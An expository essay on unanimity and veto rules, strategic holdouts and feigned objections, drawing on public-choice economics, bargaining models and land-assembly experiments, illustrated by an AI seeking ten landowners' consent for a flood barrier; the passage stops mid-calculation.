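# Strategic holdouts and feigned objections when an AI may act only with everyone's agreement

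## Why an AI might need everyone's agreement, and how a veto becomes leverage

Under a unanimity rule, an action goes ahead only if every person entitled to a say accepts it, so any one of them can veto it. Economists and political philosophers have long debated such rules for taxes and constitutions, and some people who worry about powerful AI have arrived at the related idea that an AI should act only where people agree. An old weakness of unanimity rules is that someone who can block an action can demand something in return for allowing it, and may exaggerate how much it would harm them in order to get more.

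Suppose an AI that runs a town's public works can build a flood barrier. The barrier has to cross the land of ten owners, and any one of them can stop it. After construction costs, it would save the rest of the town $2 million in flood damage, so the town can spend up to that much on getting the owners' agreement. If an owner blocks the barrier, the status quo continues and the river floods as before. An owner's true cost is the least compensation that would leave that owner no worse off if the barrier were built. For an owner who wants the barrier anyway, it is zero or less. Suppose the ten true costs add up to $820,000. The barrier then creates a gain of $1.18 million, which can be divided in many ways that leave everyone better off. The AI knows that the barrier would save the rest of the town $2 million, but only the owners know their true costs.

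### Consent where values are in dispute

People disagree about what is good, and whoever picks the values for a very capable AI imposes them on everyone who would have picked differently. Requiring everyone's consent can avoid this. If all ten owners accept the barrier, it wrongs none of them by their own standards, and the AI never has to decide whether an orchard matters more than a dry cellar. The economist James Buchanan reasoned the same way about governments. Essential Scholars (2023) explain in an introduction to his work that, because only individuals have preferences, value is subjective, and nobody can know another person's mind, only unanimous consent can assure voters that a policy is in everyone's interest.

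Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gave the idea its most ambitious form for AI. In this usage, a person's volition can differ from their decision. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then his volition is box B. Extrapolating a volition means working out what someone would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished to be, and had grown up further in the company of others. The AI would act where the extrapolated wishes of humankind cohere. Coherence rises as more people actively agree and as their wishes become stronger or more settled. It falls as more people actively disagree, though self-contradictory opposition counts for less.

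The proposal is weighted strongly towards "no". It should be "easier to counter coherence than to create coherence", and preventing something takes less agreement than steering humanity towards a particular future. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant, wiser selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

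This is only a bias, well short of a one-person veto. Yudkowsky treats coherence as a matter of degree, in which a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. In the barrier case, one owner's deep and settled opposition might defeat the mild approval of the other nine, but it might well fail if the nine badly wanted protection from the river. Under a strict unanimity rule, the strength of feeling on either side would make no difference. Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the same bias. It says that a small part of the population that strongly opposes cruelty to animals should be enough to prevent it, since few others would gain much from the cruelty. Where people's wishes don't cohere, as with pizza toppings, it says the AI should let them choose for themselves.

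Yudkowsky had doubts about the bias before he published the essay and made these rules provisional, partly because demanding "unrealistic unanimity" could leave everyone stuck with the programmers' first attempt when better rules were available. Extrapolation also starts from a model of each person's mind, so what people say need not decide the outcome. An AI without such a model has to ask people, and those who know that their answers matter may distort them.

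### The economic case for unanimity

In 1896, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued that parliament should vote on each public expense together with the taxes that would pay for it, and pass the package only by unanimity or something close to it. The English translation of his essay, *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (Wicksell, 1958), presents this more as a method for securing whatever justice is possible than as a new principle. *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2009) quotes his central moral claim that "no one can complain" about paying for a benefit that is worth the price to them.

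Wicksell also saw unanimity as a test of whether a project is worth doing. In a passage reproduced in *Knut Wicksell* (Thomas, 2023), he argued that if an expense creates more value than it costs, some division of the costs will in theory leave every party better off, so all can approve it. He considered failure to find such a division the only possible proof that the project was not worth its cost. The barrier easily passes this test, since $2 million is more than enough to cover $820,000.

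The proof depends on honest refusals, however. A vote on the barrier can fail because the barrier was not worth building or because somebody was holding out for more money, and the result doesn't show which. Thomas lists obstruction by a minority with veto power among the sources of injustice that worried Wicksell. According to Wagner, in *Knut Wicksell and Contemporary Political Economy*, Wicksell relaxed unanimity in practice to thresholds such as three-quarters or seven-eighths. The reason, according to Filoso (2026) in *The Impossible Unanimity*, is that "a veto invites blackmail".

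Wagner compares choosing a threshold for agreement to choosing a standard of proof in statistics. Requiring unanimity prevents groups from undertaking projects that are not worth it to the people who pay, but it also causes more worthwhile projects to fail in the bargaining. Lowering the threshold reduces the second kind of error but allows more of the first.

Even if everyone were honest, a unanimity rule would protect people against the action but do nothing for those whom the status quo already harms. Filoso points out that Wicksell thought consent was just only where the starting distribution of wealth was just, and that unanimity can never produce such a distribution because the people who would lose by it will refuse. Rae (1975) argued that vulnerability to the authority of others seems inescapable in politics, so neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible. The barrier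 shows why that objection has force, since an owner who blocks it also decides something for the households behind it, who never agreed to another flood. Saying that the barrier "wrongs nobody" therefore only compares it with the status quo, and leaves open whether the status quo itself wrongs anyone.

### The cost of reaching agreement

Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned Wicksell's practical compromise into a theory in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked what voting rule a person would choose for a group before knowing which side of future decisions they would be on. The choice depends on external costs, which a decision imposes on people who did not want it, and decision-making costs, which are the costs of reaching a decision, including time, effort and bargaining.

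A decision rule requires *k* of *N* people to agree. The expected external cost *E*(*k*) falls as *k* rises. When *k* is 1, a case Buchanan and Tullock consider in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, any single resident can order road repairs at the whole town's expense, and does so without taking full account of what the others pay. When everyone must agree, *E*(*N*) is zero. But the decision-making cost *D*(*k*) rises with each extra consent required. The best rule has the *k* that minimizes *E*(*k*) + *D*(*k*).

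Buchanan and Tullock hold, in the book's chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, that only decision-making costs can justify requiring less than unanimity. An AI could talk to ten million owners at the same time for very little money, which seems to favour unanimity but removes only part of *D*. The rest comes from strategic behaviour, and the reward for that grows in proportion to the gain at stake, however quickly the parties can talk.

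In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock explain why people bargain strategically. When an agreement would leave everyone better off, everyone could accept a range of terms, and each person does best under the terms that favor them most. Each therefore has a reason to hide how much they want the deal. Under unanimity, each person's consent is worth the entire joint gain, because there is no gain without it. Suppose the AI has signed nine of ten owners for a total of $1.1 million. The tenth is now pivotal, meaning that their answer decides the outcome. The town has $900,000 left and would be no worse off paying all of it for the last signature, even if the owner's true cost is a small fraction of that.

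Agreement is harder to reach in larger groups. When two people bargain, each knows that refusing would end the deal for both. With three or more, Buchanan and Tullock argue, each person feels less responsible for a failure, is less certain of what the others will do and is more reluctant to concede. *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (Hoffer and Niederjohn, 2025) quotes an earlier passage of their book, which describes bargainers' rewards as "directly proportionate to their stubbornness" and suggests that the cost of bargaining might approach infinity in sizeable groups.

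Requiring slightly less than unanimity makes holding out much less attractive. Some American towns let a property owner depart from the zoning rules unless 20% of the neighbouring owners protest. Buchanan and Tullock observe that a stubborn neighbour will hesitate to refuse compensation, since too few others may protest to block the change. If eight signatures out of ten could bind everyone at a set price, the AI could proceed without the two owners who demanded most. But one of those two might be the owner who really would lose most, and who would then bear the kind of external cost that unanimity exists to prevent.

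Hoffer and Niederjohn tested how people make this trade-off by having 17 groups of five each play nine rounds of a voting game. In every round the group first chose how many "yes" votes a decision would need, from one to five, and then voted on a point on a grid. Players lost more money the further the chosen point lay from their own ideal point, and the group paid a fee for every vote it solicited. No group ever chose unanimity. As the theory predicts, the average number of votes that participants favoured rose from 2.18, when the fee was high and the losses from distance were small, to 3.66, when the fee was low and the losses were large. The experiment measures the effect of voting fees better than the harm from deceit, because players could see one another's ideal points and so had little to hide.

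Buchanan and Tullock thought that requiring unanimity made bargaining wasteful more than it prevented agreement. They argued that rational parties would eventually agree because the gains from agreement remain available until they do. Later theorems about parties who don't know each other's values cast doubt on this argument.

### Three owners with the same answer

The AI offers each owner $100,000. Seven have true costs of $60,000 and accept. The other three refuse, and each says, "No. I would need $300,000."

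| Owner | True cost | Prefers, at $100,000 | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | $300,000 | the status quo | sincere |
| Omar | $120,000 | the status quo | overstated |
| Lena | –$20,000 | the barrier | feigned |

Ruth would lose an orchard that her grandparents planted, and it would take $300,000 to compensate her. Her objection is sincere because she prefers the status quo to the barrier on the terms offered. Omar's objection is overstated. He would truly rather have no barrier than accept it with $100,000, but he claims a larger loss than he would bear. Lena's house floods most springs, and she would gain from the barrier even without payment. Her objection is feigned because she prefers the barrier on the terms offered and says no in order to gain something. The term "strategic objection" covers both Omar's objection and Lena's.

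A holdout is anyone who withholds agreement to get better terms, whether or not they lie. An owner who said "I'd be happy with $100,000, but you need me, so pay me $300,000" would be holding out openly. A sincere objection can still be harmful if it comes from a spoiler, someone who truly wants the neighbours to flood. A note added to Arbital in 2023 makes the same distinction, between agents who really prefer to defeat other people's aims and those who threaten to do so as a negotiating tactic.

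The AI hears the same sentence from all three. If it paid them what they ask and paid the other seven $100,000 each, the bill would be $1.6 million, which the town could still afford. But the seven would have learned that they can get more by refusing. If all ten ask for $300,000, the bill is $3 million and the town loses a barrier worth $1.18 million more than its true costs. The town also loses the barrier if the AI refuses to raise its offer, because Ruth and Omar would honestly turn down $100,000. If the AI assumed that anyone asking for $300,000 was bluffing and went ahead, it would be right about Lena but would take Ruth's orchard for a third of what it means to her.

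Economists study this problem by designing mechanisms, which are rules that turn people's reports into a decision and, where money is used, payments. Three requirements come up repeatedly.

- **Incentive compatibility:** nobody gains by misreporting. A rule that pays each owner whatever figure they name fails at once, since Omar makes an extra $180,000 by lying.
- **Voluntary participation:** nobody ends up worse off than under the status quo. This is the formal counterpart of a veto, though a veto goes further, because it also lets Lena block a barrier that would leave her better off.
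- **Budget balance:** the payments to people do not exceed what the action yields, which for the barrier is $2 million.

A single final offer of $100,000 to each owner meets all three demands, provided everyone believes it is final. Lena signs because she has nothing to gain by refusing. Ruth and Omar refuse because the offer really is too low for them, and the town goes without the barrier, even though it could have afforded to pay all ten owners prices they would have accepted. The offer therefore fails a fourth demand, that worthwhile projects always go ahead. The theorems that Filoso places among Wicksell's legacy prove that no mechanism can guarantee all four.

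## When a false objection pays

When the offer of $100,000 is final, none of the ten owners has a reason to lie. The same holds for any single yes-or-no vote on a fixed proposal, as long as the vote cannot change the terms and nothing later depends on it. Lena, for example, prefers the barrier on the terms offered, so voting "no" could block something she wants and could not get her better terms.

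- If another owner also votes "no", the barrier fails whatever she does, and the lie gains her nothing.
- If all the others vote "yes", her "yes" gets the barrier built and her "no" stops it, so the lie costs her the outcome she prefers.

Ruth, who prefers the status quo, can reason the same way. If another owner objects, her vote makes no difference. If nobody else does, a false "yes" would give her a barrier she does not want. An honest vote is therefore never worse for her than a false one, whatever the other owners do. Economists call a rule with this property strategy-proof, the strictest form of incentive compatibility.

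Voters also can't gain by lying under majority voting between two options. According to *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives* (2022), Larsson and Svensson proved exactly which rules have this property when voters are never indifferent and either option can win. Each such rule has a list of coalitions that can carry the action, and any larger coalition that contains one of them is also on the list. Under majority rule the list contains every coalition of more than half the voters, while under unanimity it contains only the whole group.

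Unanimity makes it easier to see that honesty is safe. Suppose the owners vote one after another. If Lena votes "no", there will be no barrier, and if she votes "yes", there may be one, so she doesn't need to think about her neighbours' votes. Under majority rule, she might vote "no" and still get the barrier, or vote "yes" and not get it, so she has to work through the combinations to see that honesty is safe. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) includes a proof that, of all supermajority rules for two options, only unanimity is "obviously" strategy-proof in this sense.

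But "never worse" is a weak guarantee. If Lena is sure that Ruth will block the barrier anyway, her own vote won't change the outcome, so even a small advantage elsewhere would make her vote "no".

### What a "no" can change

Someone who feigns an objection risks losing something they want, so it makes sense only if it might get them better terms. The most obvious improvement is more money. If Lena refuses $100,000 and the AI then offers $150,000, her apparent vote has worked as bargaining. She might also be holding out for a different proposal, such as a wall that runs behind her garden instead of through it.

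Linked issues can also give a voter reason to object falsely. Suppose the ten owners vote separately on the barrier and a pumping station, and each needs all ten votes. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) explains that honest voting is still safe if preferences are separable, which here means that nobody's view of the barrier depends on whether the pumps get built. Now suppose Lena likes having both best, but would rather have neither than the barrier alone, because a wall without pumps would trap rainwater in her street. If she expects somebody to block the pumps, she should vote "no" on the barrier, although her favourite outcome includes it. She isn't after money, and she could regret her vote if the pumps pass after all, because she will have blocked the outcome she liked best. Less innocently, an owner who wants the barrier might block it until the neighbours agree to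 his new road.

Finally, an owner may object because of a later decision. If the town will need the same owners' consent for a drainage canal next year, an owner who accepts $100,000 now reveals that $100,000 is enough. She might refuse for that reason even if she knew today's price could not change. An AI that remembers past dealings and repeatedly asks the same people for consent could create the same incentive, because few of its votes would be the last.

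### Refusing in order to look expensive

Buchanan and Tullock argued that people with a veto have a reason to hide how much they want a deal. Piazolo and Vanberg (2025), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, turned this argument into a formal model with three people. A proposer has one unit of money to win the agreement of two responders, and she keeps whatever she does not spend. Each responder has a "breakdown value", the amount they get if the talks fail, which corresponds to an owner's true cost. It is either low (*l*) or high (*h*), with equal probability, and only the responder knows which. Because *h* is less than half a unit, the proposer could always afford to compensate both responders in full, so every failure to agree is a waste.

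The proposer makes an offer to each of the two responders, who vote at the same time. If the proposal fails, the talks end with probability 1 − *δ*. Otherwise she makes a second and final proposal. She needs both responders' votes under unanimity but only one under majority rule, since her own vote also counts.

The second round is a vote on fixed terms, so responders vote honestly and accept anything that covers their breakdown value. But in the first round, the proposer also learns from their votes. Under unanimity a high type refuses any offer below *h*, so a responder who accepts such an offer must be a low type. A responder who refuses could be either type, but the proposer now has more reason to suspect a high type, provided low types sometimes accept.

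Under unanimity, a responder gains by appearing to be a high type. The proposer needs both responders' votes, so she pays *h* to a responder she believes is a high type and only *l* to one who has revealed a low value. Under majority rule, she can leave out the responder she believes is a high type and buy the other's vote. The responder she leaves out gets nothing and cannot block the deal.

To see how large the temptation can be, let the AI be the proposer, with $1 million of the town's money, and measure everything in millions. There are two owners, each with a true cost of 0.1 or 0.4, and a failed first offer leaves a 90% chance of a second. Suppose that refusals convince the AI that both owners are high types. It then offers each of them 0.4, and both accept. An owner whose true cost is really 0.1 can therefore expect this much from refusing:

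0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37

The first term is the better offer, weighted by its probability, and the second is the value of keeping her land if the talks collapse. She will turn down anything below $370,000, although $100,000 would fully compensate her, so her objection to an offer of $300,000 would be feigned.

The calculation assumes that the AI believes her, but the AI has less reason to believe a refusal the more often low types refuse. If a low type accepts with probability *μ*, the chance that a refuser is a high type is 1/(2 − *μ*). That equals 1 if low types always accept and falls to 1/2, the AI's initial estimate, if they never do. So if the AI expected low types to accept, each of them would gain by refusing. If it expected them to refuse and ignored their refusals, a low type who thought the other owner might accept could do better by taking the money.

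For some offers, the only voting pattern that gives the proposal any chance of passing has low types accepting at random, with a specific probability. Piazolo and Vanberg give an example with a low value of 0.1, a high value of about 0.43 and a 25% chance of a second round. Low types accept certain middling offers with probability 3/5, so a responder who refuses is a high type about 71% of the time. At that probability, the proposer gains as much by paying both responders the high price as by gambling that one of them will take the low price. A low type who refuses therefore can't count on getting more.

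When the chance of a second round is 90%, refusing is too attractive for this kind of balance. Piazolo and Vanberg define a responder's price as the smallest first offer that the responder is certain to accept. With the barrier's numbers, their formulas give these prices:

| Rule and expectation | Price of a low type | Price of a high type |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, other owner certain to accept | $235,000 | $400,000 |
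| Unanimity, other owner may refuse | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Majority rule | $10,000 | $40,000 |

A low type who doubts that the other owner will accept asks for as much as a high type would. If the other owner refuses, the deal fails anyway, and by accepting she would only have revealed that she is cheap. If she is certain that the other will accept, her own "yes" closes the deal before the AI can use what it has learned. Refusing is also worth less than 0.37 in that case. The AI would have to offer her 0.4 in the second round, so it would try to save money by offering the other owner only 0.1, which works half the time:

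0.9 × (½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.1) + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.235

Being pivotal therefore leads an owner to accept less here, unlike the tenth owner in the earlier example. The difference arises because, in Piazolo and Vanberg's model, the proposer sets the terms and nobody has signed anything when the votes come in.

An AI that wants to save the town's money does best to offer one owner $400,000, which secures that owner's vote, and the other $235,000. The second owner accepts if they are a low type and refuses if they are a high type. After a refusal, the AI makes its second, riskier proposal if it gets the chance. Overall, the talks break down 27.5% of the time, even though the town could always afford a deal that suited everyone.

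Nobody casts a false vote in this outcome, because every owner who refuses really would lose by accepting. The possibility of lying still does harm, because the AI must pay low types more to keep them honest, and its attempts to avoid paying both owners the top price can make the deal break down. It could prevent every breakdown by offering each owner $400,000 from the start, but the town would then keep $200,000 instead of an expected $295,000. An AI that valued the owners' gains as much as the town's would accept that trade. With the ten owners of the original example, it could not afford to pay them all Ruth's price.

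Under majority rule, the AI offers one owner $40,000 for their land and the other nothing, and the proposal passes immediately. The first owner accepts even if the land is worth $400,000 to them, for fear that the AI will otherwise buy the other vote. Majority rule removes the reason to object falsely, but it also makes a vote in favor poor evidence of consent.

Under unanimity, a low type's price rises with *δ*, the chance of another round, because refusing becomes less risky and more likely to bring a better offer. Under majority rule, all prices fall towards zero as *δ* rises, because a refuser is more likely to end up excluded. An AI that can reopen talks easily and at any time is in about the worst position to deal with owners who have vetoes, unless it can convince them that an offer is final.

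Piazolo and Vanberg's results depend on some simplifications. Their model has only two types and two rounds, and where it allows several equilibria, they select the one in which the proposal is most likely to pass. Unanimity does not cause delay when the two possible values are close together. The proposer then pays both responders the high price in the first round, and low types collect the extra money without refusing anything. Breakdown is at least as likely under unanimity as under majority rule, except in a very narrow range of values where a proposer who needs only one vote is tempted to make low offers to both responders.

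### Holding out without hiding anything

Bargaining under a veto can fail even when everybody knows what everybody else wants. In *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2025) study people who try to gain by limiting their own ability to concede. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who described negotiators stirring up public opinion at home so that they cannot make concessions abroad. The paper's recent example is the Turkish president's public stand on Finland's and Sweden's applications to join NATO, which observers took as an attempt to win concessions.

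In their model, three or more players divide a sum of money. Before each round, every player can declare a minimum share. The declaration holds with probability *ρ*, and the player must then reject anything less for the rest of that round. Otherwise it lapses, as a public stand might when new facts give the negotiator an excuse to back down. Everyone sees which declarations have held. A player chosen by lot then proposes a division, which under unanimity passes only if everyone accepts it. If it fails, a new round begins, and the delay makes the money worth less to all of them.

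With three players there is always an equilibrium in which each demands so much that they can agree only if at most one demand holds. All three are betting that the others' demands will lapse. The chance of a deal in any round is

(1 − *ρ*)²(1 + 2*ρ*)

which is 50% if demands hold half the time, and only about 10% if they hold 80% of the time. In the second case, if each round of delay costs a tenth of the money's value, every player demands about 68% of the total, and together they can expect to lose almost half of it by waiting.

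There may also be a better equilibrium, in which each player claims exactly a third and they agree at once. Surprisingly, it requires demands that are hard to abandon. If demands often lapse, a player does well to ask for more than a third, since somebody else's demand may lapse and free up the extra money. If demands nearly always hold, asking for more merely wrecks the deal. For three players the efficient equilibrium exists only if demands hold at least 63% of the time. For *n* players the condition is

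*ρ* ≥ ((*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1))^(1/(*n* − 1))

and for a group of ten the threshold is about 92%. Below it, every equilibrium in which players use the same strategy in each round involves wasteful delay.

Miettinen and Vanberg find that the delay disappears under any rule that requires less than unanimity, even one that requires all votes but one. A proposer who can exclude someone will exclude whoever demands the most, so the players undercut each other until nobody demands more than they could expect to get anyway. Miettinen and Vanberg acknowledge, though, that their model omits external costs, which would fall on whoever is excluded.

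An AI that negotiates very fast makes it possible to avoid wasteful delay, but does not guarantee that the players will avoid it. As the time between rounds shrinks towards zero, demands have less time to lapse, and an equilibrium with immediate agreement exists for a group of any size. However, the most aggressive equilibrium also exists, and in it the players' expected payoffs fall to zero because they wait almost forever for enough demands to lapse at once.

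Commitment can also make a strategic objection sincere. Suppose Lena signs a contract under which she forfeits $400,000 if she lets the barrier go ahead for less than $300,000. If she were offered $100,000, she would be worse off with the barrier than without it. Even an AI that could read her preferences perfectly would find that she prefers the status quo, although she signed the contract in order to be paid.

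### Experiments with vetoes

In most laboratory studies of unanimity, the players know what everyone stands to gain, so the results are better evidence about how hard people bargain than about how they deceive. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, had 48 Oxford students divide £20 in groups of three. Every member proposed a division and voted on all three proposals, and the computer then picked which proposal counted. If that proposal failed, the sum shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Half the students played under majority rule and half under unanimity, for 15 paid periods with new groups each time.

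In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Some of that gap would exist even if people voted identically under both rules, since it is harder to get three votes than two. But Miller and Vanberg also found that individuals refused more often when they had a veto. In theory, a player should accept about 30% of the money, because they can expect roughly that much from another round. Players refused offers at that level 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% of the time under majority rule. They refused all lower offers under unanimity and 92% under majority rule. Under both rules, they accepted about nine in ten offers above 31%.

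Players gained little by refusing. Miller and Vanberg could follow only 22 cases in which a player under unanimity voted against the proposal that counted. These players turned down an average offer of 28% and got an average offer of 32% in the next round. Because the sum had shrunk from £20 to £18, they gained only about 16 pence, from £5.60 to £5.76. Some of them may have been protesting against an unequal division. But a dislike of inequality doesn't explain why players refused comparable offers more often under unanimity, since the comparison accounts for how much the proposer kept. Miller and Vanberg's interpretation is that a player who refuses under majority rule risks getting nothing later. If so, the difference may reflect caution under majority rule as much as toughness under unanimity.

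*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* reports experiments in which first proposals failed more often both under unanimity and in larger groups. More people had to agree, many of them refused anything below an equal share, and proposers in larger groups demanded more relative to that share.

An experiment that tests for deceit has to give participants private information, as Piazolo and Vanberg (2025) did in an experimental companion to their model. One player made up to two proposals to two others, who had private breakdown values, and the game could end between rounds. Under unanimity, the responders behaved as though a "no" had value as a signal, and groups agreed less often than under majority rule. The results for majority rule only partly matched the prediction that responders would be afraid to refuse. The laboratory evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that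 a veto encourages false refusals than for the claim that majority rule deters them. Land-assembly experiments, in which a buyer faces several owners, test similar incentives in a setting closer to the barrier.

None of these experiments let the players talk freely. *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity* (Agranov and Tergiman, 2018) compared sessions in which players could send each other public or private messages before the proposer made an offer with sessions in which they could not. In groups of five, 155 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played 15 games. Each group had to agree unanimously on how to divide 250 tokens, and the sum shrank by 20% whenever a proposal failed.

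| Last five games | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal failed | 44% | 7% |
| Share of the original sum that groups kept | 85% | 99% |
| First proposals that split the sum equally | 7.5% | 88% |
| Proposer's average claim, in tokens | 68 | 51 |

The students who could not talk seem to have learned to obstruct each other. In their first game, only 6% of first proposals failed. By the last five games, proposers regularly claimed more than the equal share of 50 tokens and other members regularly refused. When students could send messages, the typical conversation was public and short, along the lines of "Let's just do 50 each". Students appealed to fairness in 80% of the relevant conversations, and in 21% someone lobbied for their own share. According to Agranov and Tergiman, talk has the opposite effect under majority rule, where proposers use private messages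 to make the others compete for a place in the winning coalition and end up with more for themselves.

This result is the most encouraging for an AI that needs everyone's consent, since it could easily host a public discussion before making an offer. But the students could agree on a fair division so quickly because they all knew that a token was worth the same to each of them. The barrier's owners have no such obvious division. If the AI paid them all $100,000, Lena would come out $120,000 ahead and Ruth would lose $200,000. The owners could instead all accept as fair a rule that covers everyone's true cost and shares the remaining gain equally, but then each of them would have to report their own cost. Each extra dollar an owner claimed would raise that owner's payment by 90 cents and lower the other nine owners' payments by ten cents each. Omar would therefore make an extra $162,000 by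 claiming $300,000 instead of $120,000.

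## What land assembly shows about holdouts

Land assembly means buying adjoining plots from separate owners to use as one site. Economists treat it as the standard example of a holdout problem because the plots are worth much more together than apart. *Who's Holding Out?* (Winn and McCarter, 2016) gives an example in which two neighbours each value their land at $100,000, and a developer would pay $250,000 for both plots but nothing for one alone. A sale would create a gain of $50,000, but either neighbour can prevent it. If both ask for most of the gain, their prices add up to more than the developer would pay. The flood barrier has the same structure because it keeps out no water unless it is complete.

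Buyers often respond to the risk of holdouts by hiding the project. The American Economic Association's *Is it too hard for cities to get denser?* (2016) describes how Walt Disney found a site for a Florida theme park in 1964 that belonged to hundreds of small owners. His company bought thousands of acres cheaply through shell companies that posed as unrelated buyers. In October 1965 a local newspaper broke the story, and the price of nearby land soared. An AI that needs people's agreement to a project can't do this, because people who don't know about the project haven't agreed to it.

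### A holdout problem without secrets

In *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem*, Miceli and Segerson (2011) look for the simplest conditions that can stop a worthwhile assembly. They assume that everyone knows what every plot is worth to everyone else, and that the buyer and each seller split the gain from their own deal evenly. A holdout problem can still arise under three conditions:

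- The buyer bargains with the owners one at a time.
- Each sale is final, even if the project later falls through.
- A single plot is worth less to the buyer than to its owner, so an incomplete site is not worth what it costs.

In the example of the two neighbours, suppose the developer has already bought one plot. She can't get that money back, and the plot is useless to her on its own. Buying the second plot would now bring her the full $250,000, while its owner values it at $100,000. If they split the difference, the price is $175,000. That leaves $75,000 for the first plot, whose owner won't sell for less than $100,000. The developer can foresee this, so she doesn't buy either plot.

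Let *V* be the value of the complete site, *v* the value of a single plot to the buyer, and *R* each owner's true cost. The first and second owners receive

*P*₁ = (*V* + *v* + *R*)/4 and *P*₂ = (*V* − *v* + *R*)/2

and the buyer goes ahead only if *V* ≥ 2*R* + (*R* − *v*). In the example, the site would have to be worth $300,000, although anything above $200,000 would make the project worthwhile. If it were worth $400,000, the developer would buy both plots, paying $125,000 for the first and $250,000 for the second, even though they are identical.

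The problem grows quickly with the number of owners. For *n* plots the condition is

*V* ≥ *nR* + (2ⁿ − 1 − *n*)(*R* − *v*)

so when single plots are useless to the buyer, the required value roughly doubles with each extra owner. The ten owners in the path of the barrier have an average true cost of $82,000. If each had exactly that cost and the AI bought their land one strip at a time, the barrier would have to be worth about $84 million to the town before it made sense to buy the first strip. It is worth $2 million.

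The last owner in this model gets a high price because the buyer has already spent money that she can't recover. No owner lies, so even a perfect lie detector would not help her. Miceli and Segerson fix the order of the sales, so their owners can't choose to wait, but the rising prices show why real owners might want to. They also review models in which owners do choose when to bargain, and in those models waiting delays or prevents projects. An early seller may regret not waiting, even after a good deal. The journalists Kertscher and Kiefer interviewed a Wisconsin crane operator who got $895,000 for a property with a market value of $258,000 when a data centre was coming to his area. After hearing what his neighbours got, he wondered why he had signed so early.

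The developer can avoid this problem by buying options, which give her the right to buy each plot at an agreed price within a set period, or by keeping the right to cancel earlier purchases. She can then abandon the project without a loss, so the second owner has no sunk cost to exploit. Miceli and Segerson show that the developer and the two owners then share the gain equally, so each plot sells for about $117,000 and every worthwhile project goes ahead. With ten options, each owner of the barrier's land would get about $107,000 on top of their true cost.

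One drawback of options is that owners can't safely plan a move until they know the buyer will go through with the purchase. The model also assumes that the buyer knows each owner's true cost. An AI that had to ask for that figure would face the same problem as before with Omar, who gains by claiming $300,000.

### Who holds out in the laboratory

In *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain*, DeSantis, McCarter and Winn (2018) surveyed earlier laboratory studies in which participants bargained for real money. They found that an average of 9.8% of assemblies failed, with rates ranging from 0 to 59.4%. Sellers often asked for more than their land was worth to them, and those who held out earned more.

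However, most of these experiments made holding out unusually attractive. As Winn and McCarter point out, sellers typically had a cost of selling but got no value from keeping their land, so they could make money only by getting a high price. One earlier study gave sellers a value for keeping their land, but its participants lost nothing by delaying.

Winn and McCarter designed their own experiment to avoid both problems. They put 150 students into groups with one buyer and two main sellers. Each seller's plot was worth between 50 and 100 points to that seller, and the pair was worth between 100 and 250 points to the buyer. Participants knew these ranges but not one another's values. The buyer made separate offers to the two sellers at the same time, for up to five rounds, and the sellers could only accept or refuse. Each round without an agreement cost everyone 5% of their earnings. The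 buyer had to pay only if she got both plots, which ruled out the sunk-cost problem in Miceli and Segerson's model. In about a third of cases, the land was worth more to the sellers than to the buyer, so those bargains were meant to fail.

The students bargained under one of three sets of rules. Some buyers could only negotiate. Others could use compulsory purchase (eminent domain in the US) to force a sale if a seller refused an offer. The price then depended on a contest in which each side could improve its chances by spending more, as in a court case. A third group could turn to another seller, whose site was worth 80% as much to them as the two main plots. The losses in the table come from Winn and McCarter's published version (2017), and the other figures come from the 2016 working paper.

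| What the buyer could do | Share of possible earnings lost | Average number of rounds | Refusing sellers who turned down a profitable offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only negotiate | 18.8% | 4.2 | 22.6% |
| Force a sale | 19.4% | 1.4 | 4.3% |
| Buy a weaker alternative site | 10.1% | 2.7 | 6.7% |

The losses look modest partly because sellers who kept their land also kept its value. When buyers could only negotiate, groups captured just 46% of the earnings that depended on bargaining. Most of the loss came from delay rather than failed deals.

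Compulsory purchase made the bargaining much faster, but fighting over the price used up what the participants had saved. Buyers forced at least one sale in 44% of negotiations, and in the resulting contests over price both sides spent about three times as much as theory predicts. Some forced sales also took land from sellers who valued it more than the buyer did. Outside the laboratory, Winn and McCarter cite the city of Modesto, California, which used compulsory purchase to buy a strip of land for $120,000 and spent $180,000 on legal fees. Kitchens and Roomets (2015), whose experiment DeSantis and colleagues describe, replaced the contest with a fixed court fee. They found almost no difference in total gains between compulsory purchase and contracts that took effect only if every owner sold.

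The alternative site worked better, without forcing anyone to sell. Sellers who might lose the deal to a competitor had less reason to refuse a good offer. But an alternative helps because the main sellers can no longer block the buyer's plans. If the town could build the barrier along another route, it would still need the consent of the owners there. The experiment simplified that step by giving the alternative site a single owner.

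### When the buyer is the one holding out

Winn and McCarter knew what each plot was worth to its seller, so unlike an AI negotiating with real owners, they could tell which refusals were sincere. When buyers could only negotiate, 77% of the sellers who refused at least one offer had refused only unprofitable offers. The other 23% had held out strategically, and the best offer they refused was worth, on average, only 8.4 points more than their land.

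To judge the buyers' offers, Winn and McCarter worked out what a buyer should offer if she had only one chance and the sellers answered honestly. A seller's value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 50 to 100, so an offer of *b* points has a chance of (*b* − 50)/50 of covering it. The buyer needs both sellers, and her expected profit is

(*V* − 2*b*) × ((*b* − 50)/50)²

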